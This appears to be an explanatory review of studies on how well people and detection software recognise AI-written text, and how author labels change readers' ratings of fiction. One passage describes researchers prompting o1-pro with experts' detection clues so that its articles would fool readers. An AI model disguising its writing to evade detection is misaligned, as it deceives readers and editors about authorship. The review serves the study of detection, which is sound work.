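Studies of images have compared teaching methods more directly, although flaws in a picture, such as a distorted hand, may be easier to point out than flaws in text. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes a trial in which written checklists without examples or feedback produced no significant improvement. Another trial compared five lessons and found that pointing out typical flaws in AI-generated images worked best. However, Dawel, George and colleagues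 (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, consider teaching people to find specific flaws largely ineffective, and instead train them to use their overall impression of a face.

The intelligence analysts' lesson lasted 30 minutes, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026), which makes it much longer than a lesson of three annotated replies. The analysts were also already fairly skilled, with 73% accuracy before the lesson. Even successful lessons on images often make people more sceptical of real images, and the benefits of tips may fade. Researchers found that Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true stories from false ones by 26.5%, but the improvement did not last.

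## Frequent AI users who recognise AI text without training

In the training experiments on text, even the readers who learned the most were wrong about a third of the time. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports on five people who did far better without training. All five regularly used chatbots for writing or editing. They judged 300 articles, half of them AI-written, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

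### Five rounds of sixty articles

The human articles came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, National Geographic and The New York Times. Russell and colleagues gave a model each article's title and subtitle and asked for a piece of similar length. Each round mixed 30 human articles with their 30 AI-written counterparts, and the researchers tried to make the later rounds harder:

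- GPT-4o wrote the AI articles for the first round.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for the second.
- GPT-4o wrote them again for the third, and then reworded them sentence by sentence.
- OpenAI's o1-pro, a reasoning model that was new at the time, wrote them for the fourth.
- The same model wrote them for the fifth, with detailed instructions for avoiding detection.

Freelancers hired through the website Upwork read the articles without their titles. They labelled each one as human-written or AI-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. Nobody told them which answers were right.

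Four of the five freelancers in the first round had hardly used AI, or used it only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1, yet their confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, got 58 of the 60 articles right. Russell and colleagues then looked for similar people, found four, and gave all five "experts" the remaining rounds.

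The table shows how many of the 30 AI-written articles each expert caught in each round. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 30 human-written articles they wrongly flagged. The last column gives totals out of 150.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, reworded | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 29 (1) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (2) | 27 (7) | 145 (10) |
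| Expert 2 | 29 (0) | 24 (9) | 26 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) | 132 (18) |
| Expert 3 | 26 (2) | 30 (0) | 28 (0) | 5 (0) | 0 (1) | 89 (3) |
| Expert 4 | 27 (2) | 29 (4) | 30 (3) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 146 (9) |
| Expert 5 | 28 (0) | 28 (2) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) | 140 (2) |
| Majority vote | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (0) | 30 (0) | 149 (0) |

The individual results are much more uneven than the vote. Expert 3 did well for three rounds, then caught only 5 of the 30 o1-pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones. The only article this reader called AI-written in the last round was written by a person. Expert 2 had the most trouble with Claude, missing 6 of its articles and wrongly flagging 9 human ones. This reader had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. But three other experts hadn't used Claude either, and they caught nearly all of its articles.

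The design may have made the task slightly too easy. Both versions of each story appeared in the same round, so a reader who noticed two articles on the same subject could have compared them, as the Prague readers did. Hiding the titles made this harder but did not rule it out.

The results also cover only short, professionally edited nonfiction. The first five freelancers also judged Reddit stories, and the four novices caught slightly more of the AI-written stories than they had of the AI-written articles, partly because Reddit users write in slang and capitals. The published table for the stories lists a false positive rate of 93.3% for Expert 1. That column probably shows the share of human stories that each reader correctly identified as human, since Russell and colleagues say the readers did better on stories.

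### What the experts looked for

Vocabulary came up in 53% of the experts' explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The experts knew words that models overused, such as "testament", "tapestry" and "crucial". They also noticed lists of exactly three things, cheerful conclusions, and articles in which everyone quoted spoke the same way. Human journalists tended to repeat "says", while the models more often used "notes" or "explains". Only Expert 1 paid attention to names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah.

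The four novices looked at some of the same features as the experts but misread them. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts looked for specific words. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they wrongly flagged many news articles, which are often meant to be neutral. They expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite was true. The untrained readers in Prague who expected AI to make grammatical mistakes also did worse.

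Expert 3 went wrong by treating informal language as a sign of a human author, because the o1-pro articles also contained contractions and words like "just" and "actually". Expert 3 never mentioned formality in the second and third rounds, but mentioned it in 67% of explanations in the o1-pro round and 83% in the disguised round. Expert 4 concentrated on how an article flowed and why it included the details it did, and caught all 60 o1-pro articles.

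For the disguised round, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they used. They combined the lists into a guidebook, gave it to o1-pro, and told the model to write articles that would fool a reader who had the same guidebook. Four experts still recognised between 87% and 100% of these articles as AI-written. One remaining clue was that the model used titles such as "Dr." more often than journalists do. But the experts were less confident, and gave 15% of their answers in this round the lowest confidence rating.

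### Why five votes beat one reader

Across all five rounds, the individual experts were right about 91% of the time on average, while the majority was right 299 times out of 300. Simple probability explains most of the difference. Suppose five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. There are ways for exactly three, exactly four or all five of them to be right, and the chances add up to:

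10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 ≈ 0.991

The majority would therefore be wrong about two or three times in 300 articles, which is close to what happened.

The vote was useful because the five experts relied on different cues. If they had all relied on the same cue, the same articles would have fooled all of them, and the vote would have been no better than one person's opinion. Expert 3's mistakes about informal language therefore did little damage. They did leave less room for error, because an AI-written article in the last round needed three votes from the other four readers to be identified. The one article the vote missed was an o1-pro piece about the search for a hidden planet. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the experts who focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure, who found too few of their usual clues in it.

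A majority vote also does little to improve the accuracy of weak readers. Five people who are each right 55% of the time would reach a correct majority 59% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority would be right 41% of the time.

### How many accusations would be right

An editor or teacher who flags a text as AI-written needs to know how likely they are to be right. This depends on the share of texts that are AI-written and on the reader's two error rates. The table assumes 1,000 texts, 200 of them AI-written. The third row averages the experts' results over the four later rounds.

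| Reader | True and false positive rates | AI-written texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 57% and 52% | 114 | 416 | 21.5% |
| Expert, first round | 93% and 4% | 186 | 32 | 85% |
| Expert, later rounds | 85.5% and 6.2% | 171 | 49 | 78% |

Someone who accused texts at random would be right 20% of the time, so the novice's accusations are almost worthless, even though they catch more than half of the AI-written texts. The expert's accusations are much more reliable, but they also become unreliable when AI-written texts are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 texts were AI-written, an expert with first-round accuracy would flag about 19 of them and 39 human-written ones, so two out of three accusations would be wrong.

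The majority vote did not flag any of the 150 human articles. But a group that wrongly flags 2% of human articles on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 150, and it would wrongly accuse about 16 of the 800 human writers in this example.

### Whether using AI teaches the skill

The paper's title refers to frequent AI users in general. In the main text, Russell and colleagues write that they recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the first expert's, and that all four did similarly well. According to the appendix, they recruited ten people, all of whom used AI often, had edited AI-written text, and were current or former writers or editors. These ten took a test of five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five of them got fewer than four right and did not continue. One of the remaining five scored below 90% on the first round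 and also dropped out, leaving four.

Counting the first expert, five of eleven frequent AI users qualified. Their first-round results overstate their ability, because four of them had to score at least 90% on those same articles to be included. In the second and third rounds, they caught 94% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones. Luck does not explain these later results, because those rounds used new articles. These five people could recognise the AI-written text of the time. It is much less clear how many other frequent users can, since the people who failed the short test never judged a normal set of articles.

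*Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper about education, takes this result further. It reports that people who regularly use AI for writing are significantly better at recognising AI-written text, and argues that if people can be trained to do this, the skill should become a core competency for teachers and students. But nobody trained the experts in the original study, and half of the frequent users recruited after the first one failed the entry test.

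Using AI for writing could still plausibly teach people to recognise AI text. Someone who edits chatbot drafts knows where each draft came from and has to read it closely to improve it, so they see many labelled examples, a bit like the participants who got feedback in Prague. This would also explain why one of the four novices, who worked in finance and used AI every day for things other than writing, had not learned to recognise AI-written articles.

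But people with a good ear for prose may be more likely to become editors. Experience with prose was not enough by itself, since three of the novices also did some writing or editing for a living. Nine people are too few to separate the effects of talent, profession and AI use. A proper test would randomly assign people to edit AI drafts for several weeks.

Larger samples provide little evidence that frequent AI use generally helps people recognise AI text. Frequent users of language models did no better than others in the Prague experiment, but Milička and colleagues asked about use in general, and most of that use may have had little to do with editing prose.

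Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, analysed a survey from January 2025 in which 390 Japanese adults said how often they used AI for writing and then judged eight comments on a government proposal. They sorted participants into four groups by how they explained their judgements, and found no clear link between frequency of use and accuracy in any group. In the group with the most precise estimate, each step up a six-point scale of use raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.06 (94% interval −0.05 to 0.17). On that estimate, moving from "never" to "almost every day" would raise a reader's accuracy from 44% to about 51%, or to about 64% at the top of the interval. Both figures are far below the experts' scores.

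This survey was a poor test of ability, though. Seven of the eight comments were AI-written, so a reader who was merely suspicious would have scored well. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was one of the three points on the correct side of a seven-point scale, so random clicking would be right 43% of the time. Participants identified 43.7% of the AI-written comments and recognised the human one 45.4% of the time. If most of them were guessing, the survey was weak evidence of who was good at the task.

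Some evidence suggests that experience with AI helps people recognise its writing. Zaitsu and colleagues describe an essay contest run by the medical journal *Stroke*, in which editorial board members had difficulty telling AI-written essays from human ones, but those who had used language models did better. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) had two researchers rate answers to a real online survey about drones. Of the participants the raters suspected of using AI, 80% had admitted it or shown a telltale pattern of copying and pasting. Some answers were easy to spot. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most suspected AI users described a sphere, while most other people said "round" or "circle".

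Nobody knows for certain which of those survey answers were AI-written. Xu and Malkin also think the raters did well mainly because participants weren't trying to hide anything, and expect human judgement to remain useful "only for the moment". These studies suggest that ordinary use of AI, even daily, is not enough to make someone a good judge, though closely editing AI-written prose may be enough for some people.

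### A news study with inconsistent numbers

Loth and colleagues were much more pessimistic. *Can Humans Tell?*, their 2026 study of news texts, concluded that people cannot tell human and AI-written texts apart. Participants used a slider to rate how likely it was that a person or a machine had written each text, and their average ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly (t = 0.87, p = 0.38). This would fit the results for the four novices, but the data have serious problems.

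The reported total of 2,318 judgements is too low for 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts. The paper also gives a median of 12 texts per person. If half of the participants judged at least 12 texts and the rest at least five, the minimum is nearly 9,000 judgements. The statistical test that compares the six AI models implies 2,355 judgements of AI-written texts alone, which is more than the reported total for the whole study.

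The main result has a similar problem. About 98% of the texts were AI-written, which would leave roughly 46 judgements of human texts. But the reported t value and effect size (0.04) are consistent with each other only if at least a fifth of the judgements were of human texts.

The same team had published a smaller study from the same website, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), with 154 participants and 918 judgements. It reports that familiarity with fake news correlated at 0.35 with accuracy about authorship and at 0.29 with accuracy about whether the news was genuine. Political extremity correlated at −0.10 with accuracy about authorship. All three figures are identical in the larger study, which would be a surprising coincidence after adding 900 people. But the GPT-4 results differed. Its texts seemed far more human than other models' in the smaller study, while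 no model stood out in the larger one.

The contradictions may have an innocent explanation, such as figures carried over from an earlier draft, but most readers cannot check because the data are available only to approved academics. Until someone resolves them, the study should not count as evidence either way.

### Why cues expire

The dash shows why relying on a list of cues is risky. In 2025, Russell and colleagues' summary of the experts' clues listed avoiding dashes as a trait of AI text, and one expert cited dashes as evidence of a human author. A year later, many people regarded the em dash as a sure sign of AI. Neither rule is reliable, since in a test described in Rodriguez Louro's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* (2026), ChatGPT used eight em dashes in 573 words, while Gemini and Meta AI used none in response to the same prompt.

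Rodriguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, has a newer list of clues that includes the words "quietly" and "genuinely", the "not X, but Y" construction, groups of three, and long polished messages where a person in a hurry would write a few words. She admits that nobody has rigorously studied "genuinely", and warns that today's clues may stop working in a few months. Russell and colleagues' experts also used groups of three and "not X, but Y" as clues, so sentence patterns may stay useful longer than individual words.

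The best-known word on lists of AI vocabulary, "delve", may already be out of date. According to TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing*, it appeared in 2.75% of a sample of scientific abstracts from 2024, but in only 0.12% of an incomplete sample from 2026. These figures call for some caution because they come from the founder of a company that sells tools for making AI-written text seem human. Newer models may use the word less, or authors may now delete it. Either way, a reader who looks for "delve" will miss most recent AI-written abstracts.

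Cues also fail when people start to write like AI. In the same analysis, a group of AI-associated words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics abstracts after late 2022, but barely changed in mathematics. Some of the rise must come from authors who used AI, and some may come from authors who picked up the words by reading AI text. Xu and Malkin cite research suggesting that people have begun to use such words more often themselves, which makes false accusations more likely. When Russell and colleagues' experts wrongly flagged a human article, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

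AI editing may blur the difference further. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and three AI models revised 86 student essays in response to the same feedback. The essays were from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students made fairly small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, away from anything the students had written. The models did this even when asked only to correct grammar.

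A student who writes an essay and then asks a chatbot to check the grammar may hand in something with several marks of AI writing. A teacher who notices them would be right that a model influenced the wording, but wrong to conclude that it wrote the essay. If human and AI prose continue to converge, readers' ability to tell them apart (d′) will fall, however much practice they have had.

### Newer models and detection software

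There is little evidence about how well people recognise the models of 2026. In the first phase of the trial by Shu and colleagues, volunteers could barely recognise GPT-5.4's disguised Reddit posts, but they were members of the public. Nobody seems to have published a test of experienced editors on models from later in the year. The experts did well on o1-pro as a group, but Expert 3's results suggest that one person's skill may not carry over to the next model.

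Researchers have tested detection software on text from newer models. In the 2025 study, the best version of Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 99.3% of the AI-written articles, matching the experts' vote, but wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. Other programs missed most of the disguised articles. GPTZero caught 47% of them and the open-source detector Binoculars caught 7%. GPT-4o caught only 3%, even when given the experts' guidebook.

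General-purpose models have become much better at detecting AI text since then. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English, and Pangram flagged none. If 200 of 1,000 texts were AI-written, either program would catch about 194 of them and would probably flag none of the human texts. The team includes a Pangram employee and all three people who wrote the 2025 study.

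The programs do less well when a model has rewritten or polished a person's text. On a smaller sample, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly identified 81% of these texts as containing AI prose. Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as AI prose, because some of these texts had only about 2% of their words changed.

Detection software is also much cheaper than a panel of experts. Russell and colleagues paid each expert about $2.90 per article, so a panel of five cost more than $14. Desai and colleagues estimate that checking a document of similar length costs about 38 cents with Pangram and less than 3 cents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But these programs check only the texts somebody submits, and even frequent AI users may not think to question an ordinary email.

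## Short stories under true and false author labels

In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) tested how an author label affects readers' opinions of a short story. They gave each participant one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. They told half of the participants that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually had. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also rated a story higher on both measures when they believed that a person had written it.

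### Three human stories and three by ChatGPT

The experiment used only six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The preprint reports 1,498 readers, while the version published in the journal Judgment and Decision Making reports 1,682. The larger figure works out to about 280 readers per story, roughly 140 under each label.

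The effects were small. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that their ratings rose by a further 3% when readers thought a person had written them. For a story that would otherwise get 5 out of 7, these differences would be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.15 of a point. The figures need some caution, because the newspaper also wrongly says that every participant read all six stories.

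If the label had the same effect on both kinds of story, ChatGPT would have kept its lead under honest labelling. For example, if a human story with a false AI label scored 100 for quality, the same story with a true label would score about 103, a ChatGPT story with a true label 106, and a ChatGPT story with a false human label 109. ChatGPT stories with a false human label did get the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

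Six stories are too few to support a claim about AI fiction in general, however many people read them. Some stories are more popular than others, whoever writes them. If s is the standard deviation of that popularity, the gap between the averages of two sets of three stories has a standard error of:

s × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82s

Adding readers would give more precise measurements of these six stories but would not change the figure, which depends only on the number of stories. With thirty stories of each kind, it would fall to about 0.26s. Even if ChatGPT's story had won on all three themes, the result could still have been chance, since a fair coin comes up heads three times in a row one time in eight.

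The label effect is better established, because each story appeared under both labels. In an earlier experiment, Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu showed people human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories under true and false labels. According to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), readers again gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI-written, whoever had written them. But these readers found ChatGPT's stories less absorbing than the human ones, the opposite of the result in *Bot or not*. ChatGPT may have improved in the meantime, or the difference may come from the particular stories used.

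Sears and Weisberg also ran two experiments in which 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. Il Foglio reports accuracy of 39% in one experiment and 52% in the other. The researchers correctly conclude that readers did no better than chance, but 39% is well below chance. If about half the participants took part in each experiment, guessing would almost never produce a score that low. Many readers in that experiment probably noticed some difference between the stories and drew the wrong conclusion from it. With so few stories, though, a single convincing one by ChatGPT could have caused the low score.

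Accuracy was higher among people who said they knew AI systems well, but not among those who said they knew literature well. This is consistent with the results for Russell and colleagues' freelancers, whose experience with prose alone was not enough to make them accurate.

### Thirty versions of a quarrel on a bus

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story ninety-nine times. A man argues with another passenger on a bus, and later a friend gives him advice about his clothes. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and one without the letter "e". They then gave GPT-4 the plainest version and asked it to rewrite the story in the same styles.

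The 556 participants each compared five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw the GPT-4 and Queneau labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table shows how often each chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
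| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions. True labels removed that lead, but 47.8% is too close to half to show a clear preference for Queneau.

A simple model reproduces the human results almost exactly. Suppose that in some share of cases, λ, people just choose whichever passage has the human label, and that otherwise they choose as they would without labels. Swapping the labels then adds λ to the share of choices that go to GPT-4, so λ must be 13.7%. The model predicts:

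true labels: (1 − 0.137) × 55.3% ≈ 47.7%

swapped labels: 47.7% + 13.7% = 61.4%

Both predictions are within about a tenth of a point of the real figures. On this account, the label determined about one choice in seven and had no effect on the rest. However, a small effect on every choice would produce similar averages, so it is unclear whether a few people followed the label or it influenced everyone slightly.

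The 13.7-point shift may also overstate how much people are affected by learning that a text is AI-written. The human label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", so some participants may have deferred to a published author rather than to a human one. Haverals and Martin found much the same effect with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested these only on language models.

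We can generalise much better from thirty pairs than from three, although all thirty retell the same anecdote and GPT-4 was already an old model by the time the experiment ended in June 2025. The results for single styles are unreliable because only about 31 people judged each style under each set of labels. The labels shifted people's choices by 33 points for a version built on the sense of touch and by 11.6 points for the Cockney one, but each figure has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way.

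### Sixteen experiments on the disclosure penalty

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments, run between March 2023 and June 2024, in which about 27,000 people read creative writing by ChatGPT. Participants rated the writing lower when they believed that a model had written it. Raj, Berg and Seamans looked for an avoidable detail of the label or the story that might explain this penalty. Changing such a detail would let a publisher disclose AI use without putting readers off.

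The first experiment, with 1,440 Americans, compared stories in the first and third person. Changing the perspective did not reliably reduce the penalty, although readers might be expected to object more to a machine that writes "I", since it has no life to tell them about. "We threw everything at it," Justin Berg says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, but neither making the AI seem more human nor presenting the text as a collaboration between a person and a model helped.

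The failure of the collaboration label matters for writers like Cable, who used ChatGPT only to transcribe and copy-edit her own draft. If she disclosed this, readers might treat her much like someone who had asked ChatGPT for a complete draft.

The researchers call the penalty "sticky" because it appeared consistently, so the word could apply to a penalty of 3%, like the one Il Foglio reports, as well as to one of 30%. The averages include any readers who missed the label, so the penalty may be larger among those who noticed it. All the data are from before mid-2024, and Raj and colleagues claim only that the penalty is hard to reduce "at least at this time". But the Queneau experiment found a similar preference for human labels a year later.

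Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to perceived authenticity. They argue that the label makes a text seem less authentic, which leads readers to rate it lower. This is plausible, but the researchers could randomly assign only the labels, not how authentic readers found the text. Readers might rate a story lower because they think it took less work (the effort heuristic) and also describe it as inauthentic. Authenticity would then appear to cause the lower ratings even if it didn't.

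These experiments do not show whether ChatGPT's stories were any good. Raj also makes this point, according to Dolan (2026) in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Ratings of a poor story and an excellent one could fall by the same amount when the label changes.

### Ease of reading

An earlier study of poetry had suggested why readers might like AI-written text better when they don't know its source. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-experts to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, slightly but reliably worse than guessing. They judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than they did the poets' own work. Readers also rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

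Porter and Machery's explanation is that readers enjoyed ChatGPT's poems more because they were simpler and so easier to follow, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

The Prague experiment fits this explanation, since its readers tended to think the easier passage was the human one, although it was usually AI-written. Sears and Weisberg explain their own results similarly in The Beijing News's *Overseas study shows readers prefer the immersion of AI-generated fiction* (2026), suggesting that AI-written stories are more direct and state their themes more openly, while human authors leave more for the reader to work out.

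The Queneau pairs include an example of such a difference. Wright's Cockney version uses so much phonetic spelling that readers may have to say it aloud to understand it. GPT-4's version mostly uses standard spelling and adds words such as "bloke" and "geezer".

However, none of these experiments varied the difficulty of a text separately from its source. The AI-written texts may also have differed from the human-written ones in mood, subject or polish. A better test would have people and models each write an easy and a difficult version of the same story. If ease is the explanation, readers who see no author labels should prefer the easy versions, whoever wrote them.

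If that proved true, the high ratings would still show that people enjoy AI-written stories, which is a good reason to read them. But a critic who admires a story for what it leaves unsaid could accept every number in *Bot or not* and still think the human stories are better.

### Whether marking down an AI-labelled story is a mistake

Il Foglio concludes from *Bot or not* that valuing a story for the life and work behind it is an "aesthetic prejudice". Critics and philosophers were arguing about this long before language models existed.

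The best-known argument for judging the words alone is *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), by the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley. They argued that a poem should not be judged by what its author meant to do. If the author succeeded, the intention is visible in the poem, and if not, letters and interviews can reveal only an intention that is not in the poem. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding, where what matters is whether it works. They took for granted that a poem comes out of somebody's head, but they denied that its cause should decide its value, so their standard can be applied to a poem without an author.

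Roland Barthes reached a related conclusion in *The Death of the Author* (1967). He described a text as a weave of quotations from the surrounding culture that comes together in the reader, not the writer. Barthes was writing about interpretation, not about how to grade stories, though his description almost fits a language model. He objected to naming an author because it closes off other readings, and he might have objected to the label "written by ChatGPT" for the same reason.

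If only the words count, two groups of similar readers should give the same story the same average rating whatever the label. So at least one group in each label experiment must be wrong, but not necessarily the group that saw the AI label, since the human label may make people too generous. Sears and Weisberg had no unlabelled group. Haverals and Martin did, but their participants always saw a human label and an AI label together, so the effects of the two labels can't be separated.

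In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), the philosopher of art Denis Dutton argued that the finished object is not all that counts, because every work of art is also a performance in which somebody deals with a problem using the means available. A listener may admire a pianist's speed on a recording and then discover that an engineer had sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the pianist did not achieve what the listener admired. Dutton thought forgery was wrong for the same reason, because it misrepresents an achievement.

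On this view, a reader who rates a story lower after learning that ChatGPT wrote it may be judging correctly, because the same sentences can be a considerable achievement for a person and a routine one for a model. The readers who misjudged did so because the experimenters deceived them with false labels.

But by Dutton's argument, the penalty for AI-written text should depend on what was difficult and who did it. Fluent prose is easy for a language model, while avoiding the letter "e" was hard for GPT-4, so a clean lipogram (a text that leaves out a chosen letter) would deserve more credit than a smooth paragraph. A person who did most of the work in a collaboration should also lose less credit than one who did none. Raj and colleagues found that presenting a text as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty. This suggests that many readers were reacting to AI's involvement rather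 than judging the achievement, although a vague mention of collaboration gives them little information for judging it.

Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), gave a different reason to care about origins. He argued that even if someone cannot see any difference between a Rembrandt and a perfect copy, knowing which is which matters to that person now, because it is evidence that there may be a difference they can learn to see, and it changes how they look. His example was Han van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeers fooled experts. Once people knew which paintings were van Meegeren's, they could compare them with the real Vermeers, and the fakes became fairly easy to recognise.

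Feedback helped participants in the Prague experiment, which supports the psychological part of this argument. True labels can help people notice differences they would otherwise miss, while false labels would mislead them.

Goodman's argument offers less support for marking a story down. He thought literature differs from painting because any correctly spelled copy of a poem is the poem itself. When two people read the same words under different labels, there is no hidden difference to discover. The argument applies only when the texts differ, as with a human story and a ChatGPT story. Even then, Goodman did not think the original had to be better. He pointed out that Rembrandt's copy of a painting by his teacher, Pieter Lastman, might well be better than the original.

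Experiments cannot settle which of these standards readers ought to use, because most readers could be wrong to care about authorship or wrong to ignore it. High ratings from readers who saw no author label don't support judging the words alone either, because Wimsatt and Beardsley argued in *The Affective Fallacy* (1949) that a poem's effect on its readers is no better a standard than its author's intention.

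Experiments can catch readers making mistakes that no theory would excuse. One example involves Queneau's lipogram, which anyone can check by counting letters. Wright's version never uses an "e", while GPT-4's uses nine. Language models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled correctly, but in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human. GPT-4o Mini even praised a version that contained "e"s for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". The human participants were not more likely to choose GPT-4's version when it had a human label. Twelve of 31 chose it under its true label, and 6 of 33 chose it under Queneau's name.

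Some readers may agree that only the words matter and still be influenced by the label, because they treat it as a clue to quality. Suppose a reader expects AI-written stories to be 30% worse than human ones, and this expectation counts for a tenth of their rating while the story itself counts for the rest. The AI label then lowers the rating by 3%, even though the reader doesn't object to machine authorship and may just have an outdated idea of what models can do. Weisberg suspects that such ideas are common. She says in The Star that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience.

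A single rating for quality cannot distinguish this reader from one who agrees with Dutton. Researchers might be able to tell them apart by asking separately how well the sentences are written, how much the reader enjoyed the story and how much credit its author deserves. If the AI label lowered only the credit, readers would be following something like Dutton's principle. If it also lowered their opinion of the sentences, the label would be affecting how they judged identical text. Lower enjoyment would be harder to classify, because readers may really enjoy a story less after learning that a machine wrote it.

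## Whether readers notice the label, and what they already believe about AI

Readers must notice an author label for it to change their opinion of a story. In the label-only experiment by Todasco and Cesare, 43 of the 300 readers could not correctly say afterwards whether Claude's story had appeared under J. Taylor's name, under Claude's name or without an author line. All but one of the 43 could answer a question about the story, so most had evidently read it.

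Among the 254 people who passed both checks, the label made no reliable difference to the ratings. Ratings for creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend averaged 4.72 out of 7 when the stories carried J. Taylor's name and 4.52 when they carried Claude's. The average was lowest, at 4.37, when the stories had no author line, although Todasco and Cesare had expected that group to fall in the middle.

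Other experiments with fiction did find a penalty, so its absence here needs explaining. Readers may have overlooked the label, or seen it and ignored it. Some may also have welcomed it and offset those who objected. The difference matters to label designers because larger type would help readers who overlook a label but not those who ignore it.

### How large a penalty the experiment could have missed

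The simplest explanation is that there was a penalty and the experiment was too small to detect it. The standard deviations of the two groups' ratings (1.28 and 1.54) combine to about 1.42, so the gap between the human and AI labels was:

0.20 / 1.42 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations

With 77 readers under the human label and 83 under the AI label, this figure has a standard error of:

√(1/77 + 1/83) ≈ 0.16

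The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations, or from −0.24 to 0.64 rating points. That rules out a penalty of a full point but is consistent with a penalty of half a point, no penalty, or a small bonus. The 3% penalty that Il Foglio reported for *Bot or not*, about 0.15 of a point on a rating of 5, is close to the middle of the range, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

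The experiment had about 80 readers per label, but it would have needed roughly 2 × (2.8/0.14)² = 800 per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.14 standard deviations.

### Readers who forgot the label

Todasco and Cesare excluded everyone who failed the recall question, a rule they set before collecting data. Doing so stops researchers from choosing exclusions that suit them, but it doesn't ensure that the groups stay comparable. The recall question, like the attention questions in the Prague experiment, came after random assignment, so the label could influence who stayed in the analysis.

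There are signs that it did. Of the people who read *Firefly Summer* under J. Taylor's name, 27% failed the question, compared with 12% of everyone else (p = 0.012). Some of them may have named the author they suspected instead of the one on the page. A reader who found the story machine-like might have disbelieved the line about J. Taylor, answered "AI" and dropped out of the human-label group. The remaining readers would then be those who found the story more convincing, and perhaps better.

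Nobody knows whether this happened, but it could easily have affected the result. The 27% is about 13 people. If they rated the story one point lower than the 34 who stayed, including them would shrink the gap between the human and AI labels from 0.20 to about 0.08, and if they rated it one point higher, the gap would grow to about 0.36.

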